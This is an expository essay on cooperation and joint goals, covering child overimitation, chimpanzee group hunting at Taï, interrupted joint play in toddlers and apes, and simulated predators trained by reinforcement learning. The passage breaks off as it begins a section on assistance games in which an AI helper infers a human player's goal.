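One explanation is that children mistakenly think the useless steps are necessary. Derek Lyons and colleagues argued for this in 2007, and *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (2017) calls it the causal confusion account. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021) offers some support. Children copied a useless step more often when the demonstrator used the same tool for it as for the useful step, as if they thought a useful tool made the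 step useful too. But the useless step also looked more like the useful one when the tool was the same, which might explain the difference. Confusion is also unlikely to explain why adults copy steps that visibly do nothing. Király and colleagues cite a study in which preschoolers copied steps they had already found unnecessary.

That study's author thought the children saw the steps as the proper way to do things. Many conventions have no practical point that a child could see. Eating with cutlery is harder than eating with fingers, and clinking glasses doesn't change the drink. A child who dropped every step she couldn't justify would learn few customs, so she may do better to copy first.

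Children may also copy people to get on with them. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, tested whether people copy when they have little social reason to. They disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo, where a researcher posing as a visitor opened it using some useless steps and put no pressure on anyone to copy. Most of the children and adults who watched copied every useless step. In the 2021 dual-process study, children copied unpleasant people as readily as pleasant ones, but came to prefer the pleasant ones' methods once they knew there was more than one way to open the box. Wanting to be liked may therefore affect which method children choose without being the main reason they copy useless steps.

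The zoo result is also a problem for the idea that people copy odd methods because someone is teaching them, since nobody was teaching the visitors. Older children and adults may have learned to expect that strangers have reasons for what they do, even when the strangers aren't addressing them. Learning a convention would then mean copying an aim, because the child thinks the demonstrator is trying to open the box in a particular way. A child who thinks every step helps open the box has misunderstood how it works, and is copying a method for getting a result.

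## Chimpanzees hunting monkeys together

People designed the tasks in all the experiments on chimpanzee helping, but wild chimpanzees hunt monkeys without prompting. In the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire, several males often take different parts in the same hunt. The hunters have a joint goal if each male counts on the others to do their parts in a shared catch, but parallel goals if each is only trying to get meat for himself, however well their movements fit together.

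### A hunt in the Taï forest

The chimpanzees' main prey is the red colobus, a monkey that spends most of its time 40 to 50 metres up in the tallest trees. A chimpanzee weighs four or five times as much, so a colobus can escape by sitting on a branch too thin to hold a chimpanzee. Where the canopy has gaps, a hunter can chase a monkey into a tree that it can't leave. The canopy at Taï is continuous, so the monkeys have many more escape routes.

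Christophe Boesch's *Cooperative Hunting Roles Among Tai Chimpanzees* (2002) describes how the chimpanzees hunt monkeys together. They walk silently beneath the monkeys, looking for a large group low in the trees. One male climbs slowly to about five metres, and when the monkeys notice him he rushes up and they flee. As the driver, he then follows them to keep them moving in one direction, but does not try to catch one. The other hunters keep pace on the ground. If some monkeys turn aside, a blocker climbs a tree in their way. A chaser runs as fast as he can after a monkey, often a mother with a baby. An ambusher works out which tree the monkeys are heading for, hides in it before they arrive and rushes at them when they do. This either turns them back towards their pursuers or forces them down into the lower canopy, where chimpanzees are faster than monkeys.

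A capture can come at any point, so a hunt need not go through all these stages. Boesch calls a hunt collaborative if the hunters took different, complementary roles at some point. By this measure, 211 of the 274 group hunts at Taï (77%) were collaborative, and another 52 hunts were solitary. In Tanzania, only 6 of 31 group hunts at Gombe were collaborative, and none of the 37 at Mahale were. Gombe's chimpanzees need less help because the trees there are only about 15 metres high and a lone hunter makes a capture in half of its attempts, within four minutes.

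Between 1987 and 1995, Boesch recorded 1,402 hunting moves by 13 Taï males. Driving made up 40% of them, chasing 27% and ambushing 21%, which leaves about 12% for blocking. Every male took all four roles at some point, and some changed roles within a hunt. These figures depend on how an observer on the ground in thick forest judged what each male was trying to do, and a chaser who had fallen behind probably looked much like a driver.

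#### Learning to ambush

An ambusher has to predict where the monkeys will go. In what Boesch calls a half anticipation, the male waits at the foot of the right tree and climbs only when a monkey reaches it. In a full anticipation, he climbs before a monkey arrives, so he must also judge how fast the monkeys are moving and how long the climb will take. In a double anticipation, he allows for how another hunter's next move will affect the monkeys. Of 262 anticipations, about a third were full, and in only 4 the hunters chose a tree that the monkeys could not or did not come to.

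Males start hunting at about ten years old, and at first they mostly drive. Ambushes made up a larger share of older males' moves. Twenty-year-olds sometimes picked the wrong tree or changed their minds halfway, and only males over thirty regularly made full anticipations. Boesch concludes that the hardest roles take about twenty years to learn, whereas cracking nuts with a hammer takes five to seven. He compared males of different ages rather than following any male for twenty years, so older males might ambush more because they can no longer keep up a chase. This is less likely, though, because he found that how often a male chased did not depend on his age.

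Boesch thinks learning takes so long because a hunter has to understand both the monkeys and the other hunters. He may be right, but twenty years is also long enough to learn by trial and error which tree monkeys run to when another male is behind them. Double anticipation is better evidence that hunters expect particular things of each other. But Boesch reports seeing it only eight times, five of them by one male, Brutus.

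### Dividing the meat

Chimpanzees gather around a captured monkey, and the one holding it shares the meat. Boesch used the minutes each chimpanzee spent eating as a measure of how much meat it got. The table gives his averages for successful hunts. It lists hunters who made the capture only as captors, whatever role they had been playing.

| Part in the hunt | Cases | Minutes spent eating |
|---|---|---|
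| Captor | 139 | 58.6 |
| Ambusher, double anticipation | 17 | 54.3 |
| Ambusher, full anticipation | 70 | 44.8 |
| Ambusher, half anticipation | 86 | 27.3 |
| Driver or chaser | 181 | 24.2 |
| Bystander | 314 | 27.8 |

(The 17 double anticipations here do not match the eight that Boesch reports elsewhere in the same paper, so the second row is less certain than it looks.)

Boesch concludes that the chimpanzees keep track of what each hunter contributes and reward the contributions that matter most. This would discourage cheating, since a male who only pretended to hunt would get little meat. It would also mean that chimpanzees value skills that most of them don't have.

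Ambushers might instead get more meat because they are closest to the capture, or because they are dominant. Boesch replies that almost no one eats in the first few minutes, while the whole party gathers around the captor and screams, and that dominant males at Taï rarely steal meat. He says less about age. The best ambushers are the oldest hunters, and later research at Taï found that older chimpanzees are more likely to get meat whether or not they hunted, so ambushers may get some of their extra meat because of their age.

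Drivers and chasers who caught nothing ate for no longer than chimpanzees who had only watched. Driving is the most common role at Taï, so most of the work in these hunts brings no more reward than watching.

### Is each hunter out for himself?

Tomasello and colleagues acknowledge that group hunting is chimpanzees' most complex cooperative activity, but liken it to how lions and wolves hunt. In their view, each chimpanzee "simply assesses the state of the chase at each moment" and does whatever is best for itself. A male who sees another behind the monkeys goes around to the front because that is now the best free position.

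A made-up example shows how this could produce roles. Suppose a monkey has three ways out of a tree, which it takes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A hunter waiting on its route always catches it, and if two are waiting there, each is equally likely to make the catch. The first hunter takes the most likely route. The second would have a chance of 0.25 if he joined the first and 0.3 on the next route, so he goes there. An observer would see two males blocking different routes, as if they had agreed to. The third hunter has a chance of 0.25 if he joins the first and only 0.2 on the last route, so he joins the first and leaves the last route open. A hunter whose goal was for the group to catch the monkey would block the last route instead. Computer models of hunters that each learn only from reward can also reproduce something like the Taï roles.

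In a commentary published alongside Tomasello and colleagues' paper, Boesch replied that selfish hunters would not behave as the Taï chimpanzees do. Drivers make only 1% of the captures and ambushers 11%, while males following from the ground make 81%. A male who wanted meat for himself should wait on the ground or set ambushes, and group hunts should be rare. Yet the Taï chimpanzees hunt about 250 times a year. Boesch compares them to a football team, whose defenders and goalkeeper seldom score but play for the same result as everyone else. He claims only that the hunts are compatible with a shared goal, and notes that nobody has seen chimpanzees plan a hunt beforehand, the way footballers sometimes plan a move.

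Boesch's argument would be stronger if drivers got no meat. By his own figures, a driver who catches nothing eats for 24 minutes when the hunt succeeds, and a bystander for 28. If we ignore the effort, driving benefits the driver himself whenever it raises the chance of a capture by more than about 15%, for example from 50% to 58%. He would do better if someone else drove, so a selfish male might be expected to wait for a volunteer, but he has a selfish reason to start driving if he sees none.

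Sharing also changes what the third hunter in the example should do. Suppose whoever catches the monkey eats for 60 minutes and each of the others eats for 25. The third hunter can then expect to eat for about 29 minutes if he doubles up on the first route, and 32 if he covers the last one, because the group is then certain to catch the monkey. He therefore has a selfish reason to cover the last route. So when hunters share their meat, we cannot tell from their positions whether they have a joint goal.

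### The males who start hunts

Male colobus monkeys defend their group fiercely, so hunting alone is dangerous and every chimpanzee has a reason to let another go first. In *Impact hunters catalyse cooperative hunting*, Gilby, Machanda and colleagues (2015) asked how hunts begin despite this, using long-term records from three communities in East Africa. In two of them, Kasekela at Gombe and Kanyawara in Uganda, they identified five males who hunted unusually often for their age. When one of these "impact hunters" was present, a party that met red colobus was more likely to hunt, and he attacked first more often than expected by chance.

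Gilby and colleagues argue that the first attack scatters the monkeys' defences, making it safer for the others to join in. They call this by-product mutualism, because the impact hunter helps the others only by trying to catch a monkey for himself. Gilby's university describes the strategy as "every chimpanzee for himself" in ASU News' *Chaos or collaboration?* (2015). Hunting declined at Kasekela after one impact hunter died, and at Kanyawara after another began hunting less often. The third community, Mitumba, was smaller and had no impact hunters.

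These males are a small minority. Harvard's *Chimpanzees have top guns on hunts* (2008) reports that an earlier study at Kanyawara found two among 11 adult males followed for more than a decade. According to *When cooperation begets cooperation*, the probability of a hunt rises from less than 5% with two males in the party to about 40% with ten. If each male decided independently whether to start a hunt, a 5% chance with two males would rise to only about 23% with ten. This suggests that males are readier to hunt in company, or that a large party is more likely to include one who will go first.

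This is good evidence that one keen male can set off a group hunt that nobody planned. It is weaker evidence of what the hunters want once they have started. A game of football also usually needs somebody to suggest it, and may stop happening when he moves away, even though the players cooperate once it starts. Besides, Kasekela is at Gombe, where even Boesch found few collaborative hunts, so selfish hunting there would not show that Taï hunters are selfish.

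Hunts at Loango, in Gabon, have features that would fit either view. *Hunting of mammals by central chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes)* describes one or two males climbing towards the monkeys while the others sit silently below and watch. Often, just before the chase, one hunter gives a short, loud call, and some of the watchers run to join in. The caller may be inviting them, or may be excited and so alert everyone in earshot to the chase. Other members of the party take no part.

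### Do more hunters catch more monkeys?

*Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees* (Samuni, Preis and colleagues, 2018) reports on 143 hunts by two groups at Taï that Boesch's figures had not covered. Chimpanzees hunting together succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 16% for those hunting alone, and success increased with the number of hunters.

Several hunters would catch more than one even if they ignored each other. If each has a 16% chance, the chance that at least one of n hunters succeeds is

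1 − 0.84ⁿ

which is 41% for three hunters and 50% for four. Group hunts had between three and four hunters on average, so 61% is better than independent hunters should manage. But only about twenty of the hunts were solitary, and a true solo success rate of 24% would be enough to close the gap. Males may also be more willing to join when the monkeys look easy to catch. *When cooperation begets cooperation* notes that chimpanzees hunt more when the monkeys have few escape routes, and that would raise both the number of hunters and their success. Even if hunters do help each other's chances, they need not intend to, since a monkey running from one may run into another.

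Hunters were also more likely than bystanders to get meat. Among adults that begged, 97% of those that had hunted got some, compared with 70% of those that had not. The difference remained large after Samuni and colleagues allowed for age, sex and rank. Hunters did not beg for longer or pester the owner of the meat more, so persistence does not explain the difference. Being closer to the meat does not explain it either, because bystanders usually follow a hunt from the ground and often reached the captor before some of the hunters did.

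This supports Boesch's view that Taï chimpanzees reward hunting, with evidence from different groups more than twenty years after his first analysis. However, Samuni and colleagues did not control for friendship, and a captor may share with his friends, who may also be the males most likely to join his hunts. Bystanders who begged succeeded 70% of the time, which suggests that cheating works fairly well too.

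More than half of the hunts followed a "hunt patrol", in which chimpanzees search for monkeys together, moving slowly and almost silently and pausing often. One patrol lasted nearly five hours before the first hunting attempt. On days with a patrol, the chimpanzees caught something 85% of the time, compared with 47% on other days. They were also much more likely to try again if the first hunt failed, doing so on 19 of 22 patrol days but only 10% of other days.

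When a party searches together for hours and carries on after a failure, its members may be committed to each other, or the males may just be hungry, which would also make them patrol and persist more. Samuni and colleagues found higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone that affects social bonding, in chimpanzees' urine after patrols and hunts than after other activities. They suggest that it helps chimpanzees tolerate and coordinate with one another. This finding is consistent with hunting being a social activity for chimpanzees, but we can't tell from it what each of them is trying to achieve.

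Samuni and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees at Taï hunt cooperatively, by which they mean that joining a hunt makes it more likely to succeed and that hunters benefit more than bystanders. Both could be true even if each chimpanzee pursued its own goal alongside the others rather than a shared one. The study did not measure whether hunters coordinated their movements, which is what Boesch and Tomasello disagree about.

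### When the partner stops playing

Researchers can't have a wild chimpanzee stop halfway through a hunt to see what the others do, but they can easily have one partner stop during a laboratory task. Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, gave 32 children aged 18 or 24 months four tasks that needed two people. Two of these, lifting a cylinder to reach a toy and bouncing a block on a cloth, were discussed earlier in connection with why infants help. In another, the partners pulled a long tube apart from both ends to get a toy, and in the last, one partner dropped a block down a sloping tube for the other to catch in a tin can. Partway through, the adult partner stopped for 15 seconds and looked at the child without responding.

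All the children tried at least once to bring him back. They signalled to him in about 60% of the 249 interruptions, often by pointing, and some of the older ones told him to lift the cylinder. They seemed interested in more than the toys, because 30 of the 32 tried to put a toy back after getting it out, apparently so they could do it again.

The chimpanzees were Alex, Annet and Alexandra, the same three that had fetched objects for their caretaker. She was their partner here too, and the researchers replaced the toys with food. The chimpanzees did the food tasks quite well with her, but had no interest in the cloth and little in the game with the can. During 22 interruptions, they tried to do the task alone 11 times, gave up or played with the apparatus 8 times, and waited 3 times. They never signalled to her, although they had asked people for help before by handing them containers they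 couldn't open.

Warneken and colleagues conclude that the children had formed a joint goal with the adult, and that the chimpanzees had only used their partner to get food. They also consider whether the children were treating the adult as a "social tool" and just trying to get him working again. They doubt this but cannot rule it out. Part of their reason for doubt is that the children seemed to want to continue the activity, not just get the toy. The same objection applies to any attempt to restart a partner, by a child or an ape.

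The three chimpanzees never tried to bring a partner back in 22 interruptions, which is enough to show that they rarely, if ever, did so. If they had tried one time in ten, there would still be about a 10% chance of seeing no attempts in 22 interruptions. These results can't be generalized to all chimpanzees, particularly because these three were young and had grown up with people.

#### Apes that bring a partner back

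In a 1994 experiment, two chimpanzees had to pull two handles at the same moment to get food. Unlike the three chimpanzees just described, one male learned to wait until his partner was at the other handle, and sometimes took her by the arm and led her there. Warneken and colleagues discount this because it came after much practice and because he moved her physically instead of communicating with her. He had clearly learned that he needed her, which a joint goal requires. But *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) learn to act with other individuals* points out that the partner, an infant, did not reliably check what he was doing and may have been partly playing. If so, he was coordinating with a partner who had a different aim.

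In *Chimpanzees and bonobos reinstate an interrupted triadic game*, Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2023) examined whether the apes' age and the choice of game could explain why earlier studies had disagreed. They played tug-of-war with the apes through the bars, using a garden hose. An ape enjoys this game and can win whenever it likes, so it has to hold back for the game to continue. After at least three pulls each way, the person dropped the hose and stood still.

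On the first trial, nine of 13 adult bonobos and three of five adult chimpanzees did something that the researchers counted as an attempt to restart the game. Across all trials, the chimpanzees did so in 43 of 58 and the adult bonobos in 29 of 52. Most often they used the hose, for example by handing it back, touching the person with it or jerking it back and forth. Five infant bonobos, aged between two and a half and four and a half, made no such attempt on the first trial. In later trials they mostly touched the person, often their human foster mother, which may have been a plea for comfort. Alex, Annet and Alexandra were about the same age as these infants, so youth may well explain why those three never tried.

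The adults' behaviour is hard to reconcile with the view that apes never try to bring a partner back. It is less clear whether they felt that the partner owed them a game. Heesen and colleagues accept that the apes may simply have enjoyed tug-of-war and understood that it takes two. The study also had no control condition to show how often apes push hoses at people who haven't been playing with them. The apes did not try significantly more often when the person was facing them than when she had turned her back, which is odd if they were addressing her. The journal version of the study has a more cautious title, *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game*.

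A better test exists for children. In an experiment that Heesen and colleagues describe, an adult either played a game with a child or played her own game alongside the child, and then stopped. Three-year-olds tried harder to bring her back if they had been playing together, as we would expect if they thought she had a commitment to them. Two-year-olds distinguished less between the two situations. Warneken's experiment with toddlers didn't include this comparison, so their pointing is also weaker evidence of a joint goal than it first appeared. Heesen and colleagues recommend the same comparison for apes.

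#### Bonobos and interrupted grooming

Another problem is that the children had a partner of their own species, while the apes had a human one. An ape may expect a caretaker to provide food and games without expecting her to do her share of a joint task. It may also cooperate more with people than it would with other apes. Warneken and colleagues sensibly chose a human partner because chimpanzees compete with each other for food, but chimpanzees hunting in a forest have to cope with that competition.

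Researchers have therefore begun to watch what apes do with each other. Two captive bonobos, Lisa and Vic, stopped grooming to investigate a noise some distance away. Then they went back, exchanged looks and gestures, and resumed grooming in the same roles and on the same parts of the body. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* treats this as possible evidence of a joint commitment but also offers the simpler explanation that bonobos like being groomed and want to carry on. A partner who gives something up to keep the activity going shows commitment, because a preference lasts only as long as the activity is attractive.

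How bonobos leave each other is perhaps more telling. In an experiment in *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions*, keepers called one of two grooming bonobos away or pretended they were about to feed the group. The bonobos sometimes signalled to their partners before breaking off, more often if the partner outranked them or was not a close friend. In *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes*, bonobos and chimpanzees generally exchanged looks and signals both before starting to play or groom and before stopping. Liking the activity doesn't explain why an ape would signal that it was about to leave. It may want to avoid trouble, since a high-ranking partner or one it hardly knows is more likely to take offence. But people are also polite to avoid trouble, and a partner can take offence at being left only if it expected the other to stay.

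All these animals were captive. Grooming also differs from hunting because it requires a partner, whereas a chimpanzee benefits from having a monkey to eat, however it gets one.

### What would show a joint goal in the field?

A selfish hunter who gets a share of the meat will often take the position that is best for the group, so neither better maps of hunters' positions nor counts of captures would settle the disagreement. Even double anticipation is not enough, since a male can predict how another will affect the monkeys without regarding him as a partner. On Butterfill's account, hunters share a goal only if they expect the capture to be the common effect of all their actions.

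Hunts in which one hunter drops out would be more informative. Suppose the driver gives up and sits down. If the hunters have parallel goals, the others should ignore him and respond to where the monkeys go next. If they have a joint goal, they might look round, call to him or fetch him, as the toddlers did. They might also hold it against him afterwards and let him have less meat than a male who only watched, even though he had done more of the work. Boesch's figures can't show whether this happens, because they group chimpanzees by role and not by whether they stayed until the end of the hunt.

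The clearest evidence would come from males who have already caught a monkey. Hunts do not always end with the first capture, since the chimpanzees caught more than one monkey in about one in six of the successful hunts that Samuni and colleagues recorded. A captor has little to gain from a second monkey, so if he only wanted meat, he should stop hunting and eat. Parallel goals could not easily explain captors regularly putting off eating to keep blocking until their partners had caught something. Generosity might explain it, so observers would also need to check whether captors do this more for males who had hunted with them than for hungry bystanders.

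## Simulated hunters trained by reward

We can't ask a chimpanzee what it wants from a hunt, but there is little doubt about what simulated hunters are after, because programmers choose either the rules they follow or the reward they learn from. If simulated hunters with no built-in way of reading each other's goals still split into chasers and ambushers, then seeing animals take those roles in a forest is not enough to show that they read each other's goals.

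### Wolves that follow two rules

*Wolf-Pack (Canis lupus) Hunting Strategies Emerge From Simple Rules in Computational Simulations* (Muro, Escobedo and colleagues, 2011) simulates wolves that all follow the same two rules. A wolf moves towards the prey until it reaches a minimum safe distance. It then moves away from other wolves that are also about that far from the prey. The wolves have no leader and do not communicate, and each needs to know only where the other animals are. The pack nevertheless tracks the prey, chases it and encircles it until it stops moving.

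Escobedo, Dutykh and colleagues (2015), in *Group Size Effect on the Success of Wolves Hunting*, write the first rule as a force. A wolf at distance R from the prey feels a pull towards it proportional to

(1/R) × (1 − d²/R²)

where d is the safe distance. The pull is positive when the wolf is further away than d and zero when it is at d. Closer than that it is negative, so the wolf backs off. This rule alone would bring the wolves to a circle around the prey, but they might all end up on the same side of it. The second rule pushes them apart until they are evenly spaced, and they then look as if they had agreed to cut off every escape route.

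The model covers only the part of a hunt from when the wolves have separated an animal from its herd until it permanently stops moving. It matches the general pattern of real wolf hunts, not the recorded paths of particular packs. Escobedo and colleagues compare the model with observations from Yellowstone only on pack size. MacNulty, Tallian and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Group Size on the Success of Wolves Hunting Bison*, studied wolves hunting bison, which are about three times as hard to capture as elk. Extra wolves stopped improving a pack's chances at about four wolves for elk and about eleven for bison.

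In the model, a ring of six or more wolves can split into an inner and an outer ring if the wolves come too close to the prey, and Escobedo and colleagues suggest that this disrupts the hunt. With suitable distances, the model gives a best pack size of five for elk and eleven for bison. But the researchers chose those distances, and with other choices the best pack size for a more dangerous animal stays the same or even falls. They say real data on the distances would be especially interesting. Until somebody measures them, the model's agreement with real wolves is weak evidence that wolves follow its rules.

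A better test is to track every member of a pack, as *Additive opportunistic capture explains group hunting benefits in African wild dogs* did with GPS collars. It found no cooperation in one pack beyond travelling together and sharing prey, so animals can benefit from hunting in a group without coordinating. But these dogs did not take complementary roles, so we can't learn from them how other animals come to take such roles.

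### Learning to chase and to wait

Unlike the simulated wolves, real animals have no programmer to write their rules. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) tested whether simulated hunters could learn to divide up the work from reward alone. One prey and one, two or three predators, all small disks, move around a square arena for up to 30 seconds. Ten times a second, each disk accelerates in one of twelve directions or does nothing. A predator gains a point for touching the prey and loses one for leaving the arena. The prey loses a point if a predator touches it or if it leaves the arena.

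Each predator has its own neural network, which takes in positions and velocities and estimates how much reward each action will bring. Training adjusts these estimates to fit the rewards that follow. The designers included nothing to represent what the other predators want, and each predator learns as if its partners were part of the environment, like the edges of the arena. The predators also care little about the distant future. They learn to maximise

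r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the next step, r₂ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a capture three seconds away is worth only about 0.05 points now.

The researchers varied the number of predators, their acceleration (120%, 100% or 80% of the prey's), and whether a capture earned a point for every predator or only for the one that made it. Predators at least as fast as the prey nearly always succeeded, even alone, so they had little use for partners. A lone slow predator rarely succeeded. Two did better and three better still, and the improvement was mostly much larger than independent hunters would achieve by the formula used earlier for the Taï hunts. The exception was pairs in which each predator scored only for its own captures. Trios did about as well with either kind of reward, perhaps because they could use the edge of the arena to trap the prey.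 (The success rates include episodes in which the prey left the arena.)

Sharing the reward also changed how slow predators hunted. The table gives the correlation between where the prey spent its time and where each predator did. A chaser goes where the prey goes, so its correlation should be high.

| Predators | Reward only for own captures | Reward for any capture |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.83, 0.78 | 0.65, 0.01 |
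| Three | 0.41, 0.56, 0.45 | 0.17, 0.54, 0.03 |

In the pairs that shared, one predator chased the prey while the other mostly stayed in a few places and ambushed it. The trios that shared also had an ambusher. In one example, a pair that did not share chased the prey for 30 seconds without catching it, while a pair that shared caught it in three seconds from the same starting positions. Predators usually kept the same role from hunt to hunt but could swap when necessary.

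#### Do the networks track their partners?

To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers plotted their internal activity so that similar patterns lay close together. The patterns separated clearly by each predator's distance from the prey only in pairs that shared. The researchers then wrote rules by hand for two predators, which chose their actions based on these distances. One mostly pursued the prey, while the other either chased it or went to wait at a fixed spot. They behaved much like the trained pair, so simple rules can produce these roles. But the researchers took the waiting spots from the trained predators, so the handwritten rules do not explain how an ambusher finds a good place to wait.

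Journal reviewers objected that a network with no explicit model of its partners might still have an implicit one in its weights. Tsutsui and colleagues accepted that this was hard to check. They narrowed their claim to say that the predators had no explicit mechanism comparable to theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others.

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) gives the reviewers some support from a different task, in which agents trained by reward had to spread out and cover several landmarks. A simple decoder could predict from the activity of one agent's network which landmark each of the others would cover. The decoder may only have picked up where the agents were already heading, and a network can contain information without using it. Still, reward alone may produce something that tracks a partner's goal.

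#### Could animals learn their roles this way?

The hunting simulation shows that complementary roles can arise from reward alone. This weakens any argument that uses such roles as evidence that hunters understand their partners. The simulation does not show that animals' roles arise this way. Its arena is flat and empty, and every predator knows where everyone is, whereas hunters in a forest rarely know this.

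Simulated hunters also get far more practice than chimpanzees do. In two similar simulations discussed below, training lasted 60,000 and 200,000 episodes. A Taï chimpanzee that joined all of the roughly 250 hunts a year for twenty years would take part in about 5,000. Chimpanzees may need less practice because they understand something about their partners. But they also start with other advantages, since a young male can already climb and chase before he joins his first hunt.

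### Does sharing the catch help?

Zhao, Tang and colleagues, in *Sharing is Not Needed*, found that sharing made simulated predators worse at hunting. Their predators pay a cost for moving, in proportion to the force they use, and divide a fixed reward for each kill. A predator at distance x from the kill gets a share proportional to

(x + 1 − k)⁻ˢ

where k is the smallest possible distance between two animals and s is how selfish the division is. If s is 0, everyone gets the same. If s is 2, a predator one unit further away than the closest possible position gets a quarter as much as one at that position. As s grows, the predator nearest the kill takes almost everything.

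Predators killed more prey when they divided it more selfishly. Selfish predators also did better in larger groups, while those that shared equally did no better or even got worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to free riding. If six predators share equally and one can raise the chance of a kill by 12 percentage points by joining in, its expected gain is only 2% of a kill. It does better to stay still if the penalty for moving is larger than that, even though the group would benefit from its help. In the simulation, predators that shared equally hardly moved once there was even a small penalty for moving.

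But free riding can't fully explain the result. The researchers retrained predators that had learned to hunt selfishly, this time with shared rewards. The predators got worse even when there was no penalty for moving, so they had no reason to save effort. Sharing may also make it harder to learn which actions help, since a predator gets its share whether or not it did anything useful.

Tsutsui's predators faced no penalty for moving, and apparently each got a full point whenever any of them made a capture, so sharing didn't reduce the captor's reward. Meat is more like the reward in Zhao's simulation, because one animal can't eat what another has eaten. So Tsutsui's result is a poor guide to whether sharing meat encourages animals to take different roles.

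Zhao and colleagues take their result as support for Tomasello's view that selfish chimpanzees can coordinate a hunt. But they mainly counted kills, and their selfish predators may simply have been better at chasing. Their training method also had each predator predict what the others would do next, so the predators learned with some model of their partners.

#### Hunting together without coordinating

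In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) measured coordination separately from success. They trained two predators to chase two prey on a small grid, where one predator could make a capture alone. They counted a pair as coordinated only if it passed two tests. The predators had to gain more from hunting with each other than with partners that moved at random, and they had to catch prey together, or approach from opposite sides, more often than random predators did.

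On a five-by-five grid, trained predators caught prey together more often than random ones in 20 of 24 combinations of learning method, speed and stamina. But in 21 combinations they were on opposite sides of the prey less often than the random ones, and the pair gained from hunting together in only two. Atif and colleagues point out that two predators would produce this pattern if each chased the nearest prey. Learning from the pair's combined reward did not make predators coordinate more. On a larger grid, none of the pairs coordinated.

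When several actions seemed equally good, some predators on the larger grid always took the first one on their list, a move to the right. Their movements therefore depended on each other more than those of predators that chose at random, although they gained nothing from hunting together. An observer who measured only this dependence could easily have mistaken the shared habit for coordination.

### New prey, new partners and new aims

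A hunter that understood what its partner was doing should cope when the prey or the partner changes. Tsutsui and colleagues tested the hunters against new prey, steered by ten people with a joystick, for 50 hunts in each condition with slow predators. As before, larger groups of predators caught the prey more often and more quickly. The networks' activity differed from their activity with the trained prey, which suggests that the situations were unfamiliar. Lone predators occasionally stayed in one place, but pairs and trios rarely behaved so oddly. This is decent evidence that the hunters had not merely memorised the habits of one opponent. However, people were worse at escaping than the trained prey, so the new prey was also easier to catch.

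In a harder test, Atif and colleagues stopped the predators from learning further and trained new prey against them for 100,000 episodes. On the smaller grid with unlimited stamina, the new prey lasted 10.7 to 47.3 steps longer than the original prey. The predators evidently had weaknesses that prey could learn to exploit. Results in the other conditions were inconclusive because the new prey were still improving when training ended.

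The best recent evidence about new partners comes from a foraging task used in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Two agents get a reward only if both go to the same one of two places and stay there. Agents that learn together can settle on a convention about where to go, but it is useless with a partner that has learned a different one. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reported that practising in many different layouts makes agents better at cooperating with partners they have never met. In the foraging task, agents trained this way coped well with new locations but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they earned about half as much as agents that had also practised with a varied set of partners.

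Zhang and colleagues also trained their most successful agents to predict what would happen next, which depends partly on what the partner does. Without this training, agents did worse with unfamiliar partners in a cooking game. The agents' internal activity came to reflect how skilled a partner was, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it reflected a particular partner's intentions less well. Because these agents learned from more than reward, their success does not show that reward alone is enough, but their designers did not have to build in the partner's goal.

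There is less evidence about partners with different aims. The landmark experiment replaced some agents with others that always went to the same landmark. The trained agents found it harder to adapt because they had developed preferences for particular landmarks, though changes to the training helped. None of these experiments, including those from 2025 and 2026, included a partner that changed its aim during a task.

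If the chaser among Tsutsui's hand-coded predators gave up, the ambusher would probably keep waiting until it was the closer of the two to the prey, and then start chasing. It would do the same if the chaser had merely fallen behind, so this wouldn't show that it was taking over for a partner. It also couldn't try to bring the chaser back, as the toddlers did with the adult who stopped playing, because it has no way to signal and predators in this simulation pass through each other.

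## A Minecraft assistant that must work out the player's goal

The simulated hunters' training included no partner's goal, but *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant solely to serve someone else's goal. The assistant helps a player build a house in the block-building game Minecraft. The player sees the house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant sees only the blocks and what the player does with them, and the two can't talk. The assistant is in much the same position as the toddler watching the man with the washing, except that it has to work out the design of a whole house.

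### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave assistance games their formal definition. A person and a robot receive the same reward at each step:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's action, and θ describes what the person wants. The game starts by drawing θ at random. Both players know the probability of each value, but only the person sees the one drawn. They try to maximize their total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the Minecraft game, θ is the house. A correct block earns a point and an incorrect one loses a point, whoever places it.

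The robot always aims to get the person what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a robot that watches people in the morning, learns that they want coffee, and starts wanting coffee itself. The same distinction came up with infants, who hand over the marker instead of keeping it.

Since both players gain when the robot understands θ, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, the person makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples. But a robot that started with no idea of θ would conclude only that θ was below 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 0.51 × 90 = 45.9. If the person makes one of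 each, they lose 0.02 on their two items, but the robot concludes that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

#### What one block can tell a robot

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) works through a game small enough to calculate by hand. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the person wants one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person puts a block at the side, and the robot has to place the last one.

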